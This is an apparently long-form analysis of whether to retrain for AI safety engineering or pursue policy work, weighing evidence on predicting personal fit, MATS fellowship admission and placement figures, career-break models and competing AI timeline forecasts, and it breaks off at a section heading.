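A large fit advantage helps a person choose a career only if they can predict it. The best evidence on predicting fit comes from employers, who have studied for a century how to tell which candidates will do well.

For many years the standard summary was Schmidt and Hunter (1998), which put the correlation with performance at 0.51 for tests of general mental ability and 0.54 for work samples, in which a candidate does a piece of the job. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that these figures and many others were too high.

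The mistake was in a standard correction. People hired using a test vary less in their scores than the applicants did, which makes the test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees who weren't hired using that test, so researchers had been making a large correction where they needed a small one or none. Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues now correct too little, particularly for mental ability.

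| Way of predicting performance | Revised correlation |
|---|---|
| Structured interview, with set questions and scoring | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.31 |
| Interests | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

These averages come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Combining methods helps somewhat, with an average correlation of 0.47 across the possible combinations of five common methods.

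A correlation of 0.42 means that the method picks the better of two candidates about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An unstructured interview, which 80,000 Hours considers closest to going with one's gut, picks the better one about 56% of the time.

Weak prediction raises *q* substantially. Someone who thinks they have found a big advantage has probably overestimated it, for the same reason that the applicant with the best interview usually turns out somewhat less impressive at work. Suppose the graduate can judge the gap between her two roles as accurately as a structured interview predicts job performance, and hasn't yet allowed for error. Her best estimate of the gap then falls from 4 to 4^0.42, or about 1.8. Her *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.67, and her break-even median for a five-year wait rises from 2.9 years to 8.7. If she relies on a gut feeling that is only as accurate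 as an unstructured interview, *q* is 0.92 and the break-even median is more than 40 years.

She may do better than this, because she knows more about her own record than an interviewer could learn in an hour, or worse, because she has to judge two jobs, one of which she has never done, and an error about either affects the comparison. In the physics data, Sinatra and colleagues could predict a scientist's later citation record reasonably well from the first 20 papers. The established policy analyst, who has a long record, should therefore trust her estimate of her fit more than the graduate trusts hers, at least for policy.

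### Finding out cheaply

When people predict this badly, even a modest test can be worth the time. 80,000 Hours recommends testing fit in stages, starting with a few hours of reading, then talking to people in the field, then doing a project of one to four weeks, and only then taking an internship or a degree. It also suggests applying for many jobs to see which employers make offers, since employers have watched other people succeed and fail in the role.

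Suppose the graduate had no idea which role suited her and could spend four weeks on trial projects that predicted the gap between the roles as well as a work sample predicts performance. Choosing the role that went better would raise her expected impact by about 6% if output varies as it does among doctors and lawyers, and by about 11% if it varies as citations do. Starting four weeks late would lower her expected impact by less than 3% if her window had a median of two years, and by about 5% if the median were one year. Short timelines are therefore a poor reason to skip the trial unless the person already has good evidence about which role suits them.

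Taking the job also tests fit, though more slowly. In the Swedish data, badly matched workers were most likely to leave after about six months, and mismatch no longer predicted departures after a year. Swedish law allows a six-month probation period, which probably explains some of the timing.

### If most skills can be learned

The first-year student who compared a sprint into alignment research with staying at university also objected to the emphasis on fit, because it seemed to conflict with the idea that people can learn most things. Someone who isn't exceptionally gifted at mathematics can still learn a lot of it, and perhaps policy analysis or machine-learning engineering too. If so, the graduate's mediocre coding reflects how she has spent her time so far and is only weak evidence of how good she could become.

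80,000 Hours accepts much of this. Its career guide tells readers to ask what they could become good at, and suggests they compare their rate of improvement with that of others at the same stage.

In the American wage data, the main problem seems to be the speed of learning. Guvenen and colleagues treat ability as how fast a person picks up a skill, and they find that the pay gap widens with time, as one would expect if badly matched workers keep learning but do so more slowly. Wages also grew more slowly for workers with more ability than their job needed, perhaps because they had less to learn. So the student may be right that the graduate could become a good engineer, but if she has only a few years, what matters is how good she would be by the second or third.

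One reader told the student that the most impressive people they had known all felt drawn to their field, which made learning easier and protected them from burnout. This is weak evidence, since the reader would be less likely to remember people who felt equally drawn to their field but achieved little. *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes* summarises better evidence from a meta-analysis covering more than 60 years of research. Among employed people, the match between interests and work correlated with performance (0.30) and persistence (0.36).

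Other researchers have found a weaker link with performance. *Interest congruence and performance* notes that two large meta-analyses published within about a year of each other disagreed about how well the match predicts performance. Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24, but it varied widely between settings. In about one in ten, it was probably −0.08 or lower, so interest did not help.

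Being good at something may also cause interest in it, because people often come to like what they do well. Still, the link with persistence supports the claim that interest sustains effort, and this effect probably matters more for a six-year path than for a one-year sprint. If the graduate finds engineering dull but bearable, her effort will decline somewhat over a decade, but perhaps very little before 2029.

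### A plausible range for *q*

For someone who has a real reason to think one role suits them better, a *q* between 0.5 and 0.9 is defensible if the typical person does equal good in both roles. The wage studies point to about 0.8 to 0.85, or about 0.6 if employers keep most of the gains from a good match. The spread of output in complex jobs implies about 0.74 for the median person, and the spread of citations implies 0.56. Once the graduate allows for weak prediction, her fourfold gap becomes a ratio of about 0.56, before she counts engineering's higher average value.

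About 0.7 is a reasonable starting point for a person with ordinary evidence, such as good grades and some encouragement from people in the field. For a five-year wait, the break-even median is then just under ten years, compared with five years at the bottom of the range and 33 at the top. The figure changes if one role does more good on average. If engineering is worth 1.2 times as much as policy, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.84.

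A ratio below 0.5 needs better evidence. The analyst might have that evidence if she had written several briefs that changed legislation and had struggled through two programming courses. Such a low ratio is also plausible when someone lacks a skill the other role requires, such as fluent Mandarin for a job analysing Chinese policy.

The range comes from studies of people outside alignment work: Americans who were young in 1979, Swedish men, and physicists who stayed in physics for at least 20 years. AI tools may since have changed the gap between novices and experts. The studies also measure everything a person produces, including what a replacement would have produced anyway.

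Pay and citations are also limited as measures of impact because they can't fall below zero, while impact can. A cook who doesn't suit the job makes fewer good meals, but a persuasive policy writer with poor judgement can talk legislators into a rule that makes AI less safe.

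## Records of how long retraining takes and how often it works

The graduate assumes that she can learn engineering in one year and that a safety team will then hire her. The best records for checking these assumptions come from research fellowships, in which newcomers spend a few months on a project with an experienced researcher. MATS, the fellowship that Ryan Kidd helps run, publishes unusually detailed figures.

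### The odds of getting a place

MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* An automated screen removed about one applicant in ten. MATS then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and turned down nearly 1,200 more. The remaining 804 could apply to particular research groups, which ranked only 189 of them.

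| Research area | Applicants | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

People could pick several areas, and the table counts them in each one. So the graduate can tell from it that both policy and technical places are scarce, but not whether policy places are harder to get.

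Competition has also grown quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for the winter 2024–25 round and 2,210 for summer 2026.

A rejection is fairly weak evidence that someone would do the work badly. MATS (2026) reviewed its past selection and found that in three earlier rounds, everything in the applications together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. The test may still be useful, because people who got in despite a low score probably had other strengths, but MATS now recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

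MATS is also a small part of the field's training. Kairos and Constellation count about as many places across all research fellowships in 2026 as this one round of MATS had applicants, so someone MATS turns down may well get a place elsewhere. But the field is still so small that employers would have to grow very fast to hire most of a year's fellows afterwards.

### What fellows did next

In 2026 MATS reported that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Older records are more detailed, but each covers a different group of people.

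utilistrutil's *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) covers the first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. 72 alumni answered the survey, 46% of the total, and 78% of them described their work as alignment research or something close to it, including independent research. If none of the alumni who didn't answer were doing such work, the true share would be 36%. If all of them were, it would be 90%.

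*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* follows fellows who had done well enough to win extra months of funding. It reports that within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some related work. The other 17% hadn't found a job by December 2024. A third of the fellows were doing independent research and 22% were taking a PhD. Only 6% were working at technical safety organisations, which is discouraging for someone who wants to join a safety team.

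These people's prospects may have improved later. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, everyone who answered from this group was at an AI safety organisation, but that was only four people, out of 36 on the extension. Across all rounds, 83–100% of respondents were at AI safety organisations according to the survey's table, but 50–80% or more according to its written summary. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats its results as an upper bound.

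| People covered | What they were doing |
|---|---|
| 72 alumni of the first four programmes, surveyed in 2024 | 78% in alignment work, including independent research |
| Fellows on the spring 2024 extension | 61% full-time on AI safety, 22% on related work, 17% without a job |
| 106 alumni who chose to answer in 2025 | 83–100% at AI safety organisations, depending on the round |
| Alumni who graduated before 2025, as reported in 2026 | 80% in AI safety or security |

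Many of these people would probably have found safety work without the fellowship. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS picks the best applicants rather than those whose careers it could change most. It wants fellows who will soon be able to lead research and supervise others. An 80% success rate among people chosen this way is weak evidence of how an average applicant would do with the same training.

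Fellowships probably help, partly by making people easier to hire. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. This fits MATS's interviews with hiring managers, who said they relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on the word of a colleague they trusted. Some found even a three-month project too short to show whether a person could work independently.

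If 61–80% of the people MATS admits go on to full-time safety work, these figures give an average applicant a 3–5% chance of getting there through a single MATS application. Most people can apply to several programmes and to jobs, so their overall chance is higher. Nobody seems to have published the share of people trying to enter the field who succeed, which is the figure the graduate most needs.

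### How long a fellowship takes

Applications for the autumn 2026 round of MATS closed on 7 June, and the programme ran from 28 September to 4 December. It lasted less than ten weeks but ended about six months after the deadline. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which starts about two weeks later. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says that about 80% of fellows who applied for an extension in recent rounds got one. Fellows who do both finish 12 to 18 months after the application deadline.

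Fellows do research throughout, so not all of this time counts as retraining. But the graduate would need to learn engineering before she had much chance of getting in. If that takes a year, her retraining takes between one and a half and two and a half years. The lower figure assumes she finds a job straight after the main programme, and the higher figure assumes she needs the extension and produces little of use before it ends. Retraining times in this range lower the break-even median from 2.9 years to between 2.0 and 2.6 at her fit ratio of 0.3, and from 9.7 years to between 6.8 and 8.7 at a more ordinary ratio of 0.7.

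Even that may be too optimistic for the job she has in mind. Hiring managers told MATS that some staff at the leading AI companies do safety research while others build the results into products. The companies fill the product roles mostly with their existing engineers, because the work takes skills that people usually develop over years in industry. An average engineer with one year's training would have a better chance in research, though she might not get in at all.

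### The claim that three months is enough

In 2026 an adviser at 80,000 Hours wrote that people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months if they are efficient and driven. The adviser had spoken with hundreds of people who wanted to work on the risks from AI, and almost all of those who found jobs had followed similar steps. They spent a couple of dozen hours on background reading, tested their fit with small projects, published their work, talked to people in the field and applied early.

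This is useful evidence about what successful people did, but the adviser doesn't say how many others took the same steps without success. If most people on those calls did the reading and built the projects, those steps would be common both among people who succeeded and among people who didn't.

Three months is also shorter than the wait between the MATS application deadline and the program's first day. The claim must therefore mostly apply to people who can go straight into a job or a short project, such as experienced operations managers. The same adviser says people without relevant experience may first need about a year to build skills in a job outside AI safety, such as software engineering or working for a member of Congress.

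The claim matters a lot for people who can retrain that fast. If the policy analyst could find safety work worth twice as much as her present job, retraining in three months instead of a year would cut her break-even median from one year to three months.

### What a career break has to offer

Many people leave a job to prepare full-time. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025) works out when that is worth the risk. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives $18,000 a year to charity and has saved enough to spend six months applying for AI safety jobs. If she doesn't get one, she goes back to her old job and is $25,000 worse off.

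The model needs four inputs: the yearly cost of the break, the yearly gain if she gets a job, the number of suitable openings a year, and a discount rate, which measures how much less she values a gain the longer she has to wait for it. It treats every application as an independent draw with the same chance of success. The break is worth taking if that chance is higher than

(yearly cost × discount rate) ÷ (openings a year × yearly gain).

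In the post, the new job would cost Alice $78,000 a year in lower pay and donations. Suppose she values the good she would do in it at $100,000 a year, so her yearly gain is $22,000. Suppose also that she finds 24 suitable openings a year and uses a discount rate of one-third. The break costs $50,000 a year, so the threshold is

($50,000 × 1/3) ÷ (24 × $22,000) = 3.2%.

At that discount rate, a permanent gain of $22,000 a year is worth three years' gain, or $66,000. A full year of searching costs $50,000, so she breaks even if she can expect about 0.76 offers a year, which is about what 24 applications with a 3.2% chance each would yield. Over six months, she would have just under a one-in-three chance of finding a job. It can therefore be reasonable to attempt a move that will probably fail.

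The discount rate can represent the chance that Alice's window of influence closes. A rate of one-third a year corresponds to a median of 2.1 years until it closes. If her median is five years instead, the threshold falls from 3.2% to 1.3%, because she would have longer to benefit from the new job. As with the analyst, short timelines make it harder to justify giving up useful work to look for something better.

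The author argues that too many people will take such a bet. One more application costs Alice the equivalent of about $690 a year, while the field loses the $18,000 a year she would have donated. But the $18,000 figure applies only if a failed break lasts forever. Over six months she would withhold about $9,000, which at a discount rate of one-third is equivalent to about $3,000 a year. The field's cost is then about four times hers, rather than 26 times.

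Whether too many people apply depends on how much the best applicants differ from the rest. If a few are vastly better, the field gains from many attempts because some will turn up exceptional people, but if most applicants are similar, extra attempts mostly waste time and donations. The author says nobody has measured this for AI safety, and thinks someone in Alice's position should usually keep donating unless they have good evidence that they would be exceptional.

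### When one rejection predicts the next

The model's weakest assumption is that applications are independent. The author admits this probably makes Alice's chances look too good, since a person whose skills don't suit one job is less likely to suit a similar one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum discussion updated in September 2026, says that organisations often recruit for very similar skills. If they do, the same weakness could lead all of them to reject an applicant.

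Suppose each application has a 5% chance of success on average, comfortably above the 3.2% threshold. The invented figures below compare two ways of getting that average. In the first, every application has a 5% chance, regardless of how the others turned out. In the second, one in four people with Alice's background has a 20% chance on each application and the rest have no chance, and Alice doesn't know which group she is in.

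| | Chance of finding a job | Expected gain from the break |
|---|---|---|
| Independent applications, six months | 45% | +$10,200 |
| Linked applications, six months | 23% | −$5,300 |
| Linked applications, stopping after six weeks | 11% | +$1,600 |

Linking the applications halves her chance of finding a job and makes a good bet a bad one. It also changes how long she should try. In the original model, the length of the break doesn't affect the threshold, because each month is the same bet as the last. With linked applications, each rejection makes it more likely that she is in the group nobody will hire. After three rejections, the chance that her next application succeeds falls from 5% to 2.9%, which is below the threshold, so she should go back to work.

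Research groups ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants to MATS for summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* An earlier rejection therefore doesn't rule a person out. But people who came close or have improved since are more likely to reapply, so the figures don't show that trying again would help everyone. Most of the returning applicants' advantage came from passing the early stages. Among those who reached the last stage, research groups ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants.

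Someone in doubt can apply before resigning, as the post advises. The post also suggests treating a refused career-transition grant as a reason to keep the job. If Alice sends her first three applications in the evenings, she learns nearly as much from the replies as she would after resigning, and she loses almost no pay.

### Break-even timelines when the outcome is uncertain

The break-even rules for the graduate assumed that retraining would work. Suppose instead that she spends a year learning engineering and has only some chance of getting a safety job. If she fails, she starts her six years of policy preparation a year late. Given that risk, she should try engineering first only if her median estimate for the window is shorter than the figure in the table.

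| Chance that retraining works | Break-even median at *q* = 0.3 | Break-even median at *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 50% | 2.4 years | 7.9 years |
| 20% | 1.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 6%, about the rate of offers at MATS | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |

A 50% chance of failure makes surprisingly little difference, because if she fails, she loses a year and can still take the option she would otherwise have chosen. If her chance of success is only 20%, her timelines have to be much shorter for the attempt to make sense. At 6%, it makes sense only if she thinks the window is likely to close within a year or so, and in that case she might not finish retraining in time.

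The table slightly understates the case for engineering because it treats the policy job as certain. If she has an even chance of success on each path, and would try the other after failing at one, the break-even median at *q* = 0.3 rises to about 4.1 years. This assumes she would discover a failure in policy only at the end of her six years, but a failure in engineering after one. When both outcomes are uncertain, this difference is a reason to start with the path where she would find out sooner whether she can succeed.

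The analyst loses more from a failed attempt, because she gives up a year of useful work to make it. She can avoid most of that loss, without changing her odds of success, by applying from her current job and leaving only once an employer or fellowship has accepted her.

### People who have tried

People who write about their own career changes aren't a random sample, and those who gave up are probably the least likely to write. Their accounts are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often retraining works, but they show what made a move quick or slow.

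One software engineer finished their studies in summer 2023 and left their job, expecting to need several years to build skills and contacts. They found work in AI policy after three months. They had volunteered at an AI safety centre, and in December its director told them about an opening to organise a policy event. They had already seen the advertisement and ignored it because it described an internship and asked for event-planning experience they didn't have.

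They organised international policy events from January 2024 to February 2025. The first took nine months and was the hardest job they had ever done. They later wished they had insisted on a fixed amount of mentoring each week. Afterwards they took a break and started looking for a new project. Their case supports the three-month claim for a person with some financial freedom and a well-placed friend. The move was so quick because the work was mainly operations, which they could learn on the job.

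The researcher who became co-director of an AI safety group in Cambridge in 2024 also moved without formal retraining. So did Kidd, who had a physics PhD and had run a student group for several years. After a six-week reading group, Kidd joined the MATS pilot as one of five participants and gave its organisers so much advice that they asked Kidd to help run the next round. All three moved into work that used skills they already had, whereas the graduate wants to learn a new one.

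One person who tried that left their job in 2017 to study machine learning on their own. They followed a curriculum that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had outlined on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and discussed the plan with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser. After a year they were burned out and demoralised, and had no offers from the safety organisations they had applied to, which included OpenAI and Ought. There were far fewer employers then, and they seem to have applied to only about four, but their plan was sensible and a year of full-time study still wasn't enough to get an offer.

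Kidd recalls that in summer 2022, when money for AI safety projects was plentiful, a great many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to be near the field, and very few of them got jobs. Kidd thinks they came about two years too early. This is a recollection rather than a count, but it suggests that the chance of success depends partly on how many employers are hiring that year.

The formulas leave out the time lost to burnout after a failed attempt. Suppose the analyst quits her job to retrain for a year and has an even chance of getting a role worth twice as much. Her break-even median is 1.7 years if she can return to her old work immediately after failing, and 2.0 years if she needs six months to recover first. The average effect is modest, but it falls entirely on the people who fail.

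Other people were still searching when they wrote. A year after first hearing of effective altruism, a 57-year-old commented on *Update from Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, a post about changing career late in life, that they were spending all their time studying, reading, meeting people and looking for a job. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus writes of rejection emails from AI safety organisations and of no longer knowing where they fit in the field. When Prometheus briefly ran an AI startup, more than 300 people applied for each role, even though the company never advertised. Both searches may have succeeded since, but each had already lasted more than three months or at least brought several rejections.

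The advice to keep a job while applying doesn't work for everyone. One commenter tried to do AI safety projects in their spare time, but their job left them too little energy. They couldn't easily find another job with better hours and similar pay, so they preferred to quit without funding and work on safety full-time until somebody paid them or they had to go back to a job. Part-time programmes may suit such people if they can at least reduce their hours. One of these programmes, SPAR, is remote and doesn't pay a stipend. It accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS.

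## What forecasts say about the time left

If the graduate started learning engineering today and then completed a research fellowship, she could expect to begin useful safety work between mid-2028 and mid-2029. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably exist by the end of 2027. Other forecasters give dates in the late 2030s or around 2050, though for different events.

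### The current forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts for two milestones. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Everyone on the project thinks this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Project members give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

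The biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues' forecasts was a METR report on research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

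Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending the trend in how much people say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The project's full model gives a median of February 2027 among the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them start from METR's report or from Anthropic's figures about itself, so they could all be wrong together. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

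In the spring of 2026 Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a range of 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039, for when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The group assumed no slowdown and no catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gives even later dates. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

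The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happens by then. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and an overall median around 2057.

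Toby Ord's forecast falls between those of the AI Futures Project and the panel. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), he kept to his median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He thought it unlikely that such AI would arrive within nine months, but couldn't rule it out. His forecast is a personal judgement, based largely on how much well-informed people disagree.

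### Why the dates differ

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. An AI system could replace Anthropic's researchers well before it outperformed good professionals in every office job at an affordable price. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. He thinks the system might take from six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

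The forecasts also differ in whether they account for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher and Sentinel's spring forecast both leave one out, while the institute's panel had to allow for one. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow development would therefore need to add time to the AI Futures Project's dates.

But Ord and the AI Futures Project would still disagree even if they used the same definition and assumptions. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to lead quickly to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything. Ord thinks it probably won't cause such rapid progress. He thinks much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small improvements, which current models may manage, or needs rare new ideas, which he says they haven't yet shown they can produce. His forecast and the panel's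 predate METR's report, and either might give an earlier date if it were made today.

The panel has probably underestimated near-term progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. While the survey was still running, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it by more than AI experts had, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the panel's later dates somewhat, but success at software tasks is weak evidence of when AI will outperform lawyers and managers.

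These dates don't mark the end of the graduate's window of influence. thezvi lists several events that people mean by "timelines", including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This point could come before AI visibly transforms anything. Lifland, whom thezvi quotes, is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

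The time left could also be much longer than the AI Futures Project's dates suggest. Ord expects a delay while companies adopt a superintelligent system, in addition to the time the system might need to learn senior jobs. He told Wiblin that the world might not be much transformed a couple of years after such a system existed.

If he's right, automated research might end the graduate's usefulness as an engineer while leaving plenty of work for policy writers. Suppose her engineering window has a median of 1.1 years, lasting until about the end of 2027, and her policy window has a median of five years. Even after six years of preparation, policy would be the better choice unless she did more than three times as much good per year in engineering as in policy. She expects to do less than a third as much. Which window closes first may therefore matter more to her than whether AI arrives in 2027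 or 2029.

### How one forecaster's median has moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, has published forecasts for long enough to show how unstable these estimates are. The table's dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last column shows which role would have been better for someone with the graduate's *q* of 0.3 and a five-year extra wait, whose break-even median is 2.9 years.

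| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Better role at *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | Policy |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | Policy |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | Policy |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | Engineering |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | Policy |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 3.2 | Policy |
| November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | 1.1 | Engineering |

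(The November 2020 forecast was for a point of no return, and the others are for AGI or something close to it. The last row uses the middle of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range.)

A person who followed these medians would have changed direction three times, twice in 2026. Yet every date since late 2020 falls between 2027 and the end of 2030, a narrow range for such an uncertain event. The advice keeps reversing because little time is left, so a shift of two or three years can double or halve the remaining time.

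Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, partly because of an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He later chose a still later date because progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he made his forecast about a year and a half earlier after AI coding improved faster than he'd expected. Lifland's median also moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, and then became earlier.

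By August 2026 the forecasts seemed to be stabilizing. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR's report implied an acceleration that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance. Forecasters who are open about their uncertainty and publish full distributions can still be this badly surprised.

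Group forecasts change too. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. Forecasts from the 2026 panel's superforecasters imply about a 40% chance by 2047, although the two groups answered different questions.

### The forecasts in the break-even table

The next table applies the rule to someone whose better-suited role starts later than the poorer-fitting one. It treats each forecast's median as the median closing time for the window and assumes the same chance of closing each year. The better-suited role is the better choice when *q* is below the figure shown.

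| Forecast | Median, in years from now | Better role starts 2 years later | Better role starts 5 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert-dominating AI | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Ord, transformative AI | 11.5 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | 31 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the graduate would have to be more than 20 times as productive in policy as in engineering to justify waiting five extra years, and studies of fit don't suggest that many people have an advantage near that size. With her *q* of 0.3, engineering is clearly the better choice.

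Ord's forecast favours policy at both her *q* of 0.3 and the more typical 0.7, though only narrowly at 0.7. The panel's forecast favours policy at any *q* below 0.89. At 0.9, where fit hardly matters, all three forecasts favour engineering if the extra wait is five years. If the extra wait is only two years, Ord's forecast and the panel's both clearly favour the better-suited role at 0.7.

If the policy analyst has to retrain for a year before taking a more urgent job, the new job must be worth about 1.9 times her present one to justify the switch under the AI Futures Project's forecast, but only 1.06 times under Ord's.

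### What the median leaves out

Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, with a median a little under five years away, shows why Lawsen warned against treating a median as a deadline. If the graduate had treated that median as a deadline, she would have rejected a six-year path whatever her fit. Under the constant-rate rule, she would have chosen policy at any *q* below 0.49.

His full distribution favored the longer path even more. He gave a 28% chance that AI would reach the milestone before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term and 13% for the one after. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. By those figures, she had about a 43% chance of finishing her preparation in time, and if she did, she could expect a good number of useful years. Measured by useful years over the following 30 years, policy was the better choice at any *q* below about 0.56.

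The error can be much larger for someone who puts most of their weight on a very early date. Suppose the graduate gives the AI Futures Project's forecast 90% of the weight and Ord's 10%. Her median is about 1.3 years, and a rule based on the median alone would favour policy only if *q* were below 0.06. But over the next 30 years she can expect about 2.1 useful years as an engineer and 0.9 as a policy writer, so policy is better at any *q* below 0.45.

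The one-in-ten chance that Ord is right accounts for nearly all of the policy path's value and more than half of the engineering path's. If AI arrives next year, she achieves very little on either path, so that scenario has little effect on the comparison, however likely it is.

The main objection to this reasoning is that work may have more leverage in the early scenario. If a year's work counts for three times as much there, Levin's rough weight, the figure falls from 0.45 to 0.27. That is just below her *q* of 0.3, so engineering comes out slightly ahead. A person with very short timelines therefore needs an estimate of leverage at least as much as a more precise date.

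### Changing plans after a revision

The graduate can also change direction more than once, but each change delays her career. Suppose she had settled on policy before November and now considers spending a year learning engineering. If the AI Futures Project is right, switching gains her the equivalent of about 0.2 years of established policy work. If Ord is right and she returns to policy after that year, she loses the equivalent of about 0.7 years, because her policy career starts a year later.

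She should therefore switch only if she is at least 76% confident that the AI Futures Project's forecast is right rather than Ord's, or 51% if she gives early work three times the weight. If she couldn't go back, she would need to be 96% confident, or 88% with the extra weight. These figures assume that she can find out within a year which forecast is right. That may be too optimistic, because Kokotajlo's median has often moved both earlier and later.

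One revision, even a large one from careful forecasters, probably shouldn't make someone that confident, but it should still prompt people near their break-even point to reconsider. The spring revision of a year and a half moved the constant-rate figure for a five-year wait from 0.49 to 0.34, which mattered to anyone whose *q* lay between the two. If the expert panel moved its overall median five years closer, the figure would fall only from 0.89 to 0.87, and hardly anyone would have reason to change their choice.

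She could wait for more evidence, since the AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter. A three-month delay would reduce the engineering path's value by about 15% if the project's forecasts are right, but by less than 2% if Ord's are. She can avoid some of that loss by applying for jobs and trying out both kinds of work in the meantime.

thezvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, and also bad if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later. Six years of preparation with no useful work along the way fails the first test. A junior policy post that she could start within three months would pass both. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, it would beat a year of engineering training if she did even a fifth as much good there as she eventually expects to do as a policy writer, and if AI took longer she would already be building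 the career that suits her.

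## Tests of AI as a researcher and what they imply for human skills

If the graduate starts learning engineering now, AI systems will keep getting better at it while she learns. Her fit ratio of 0.3 is for today's job, but by the time she joins a safety team, the job may mostly be telling AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) what to build and checking their work. AI's help could also shorten her retraining.

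### Research questions the models hadn't seen

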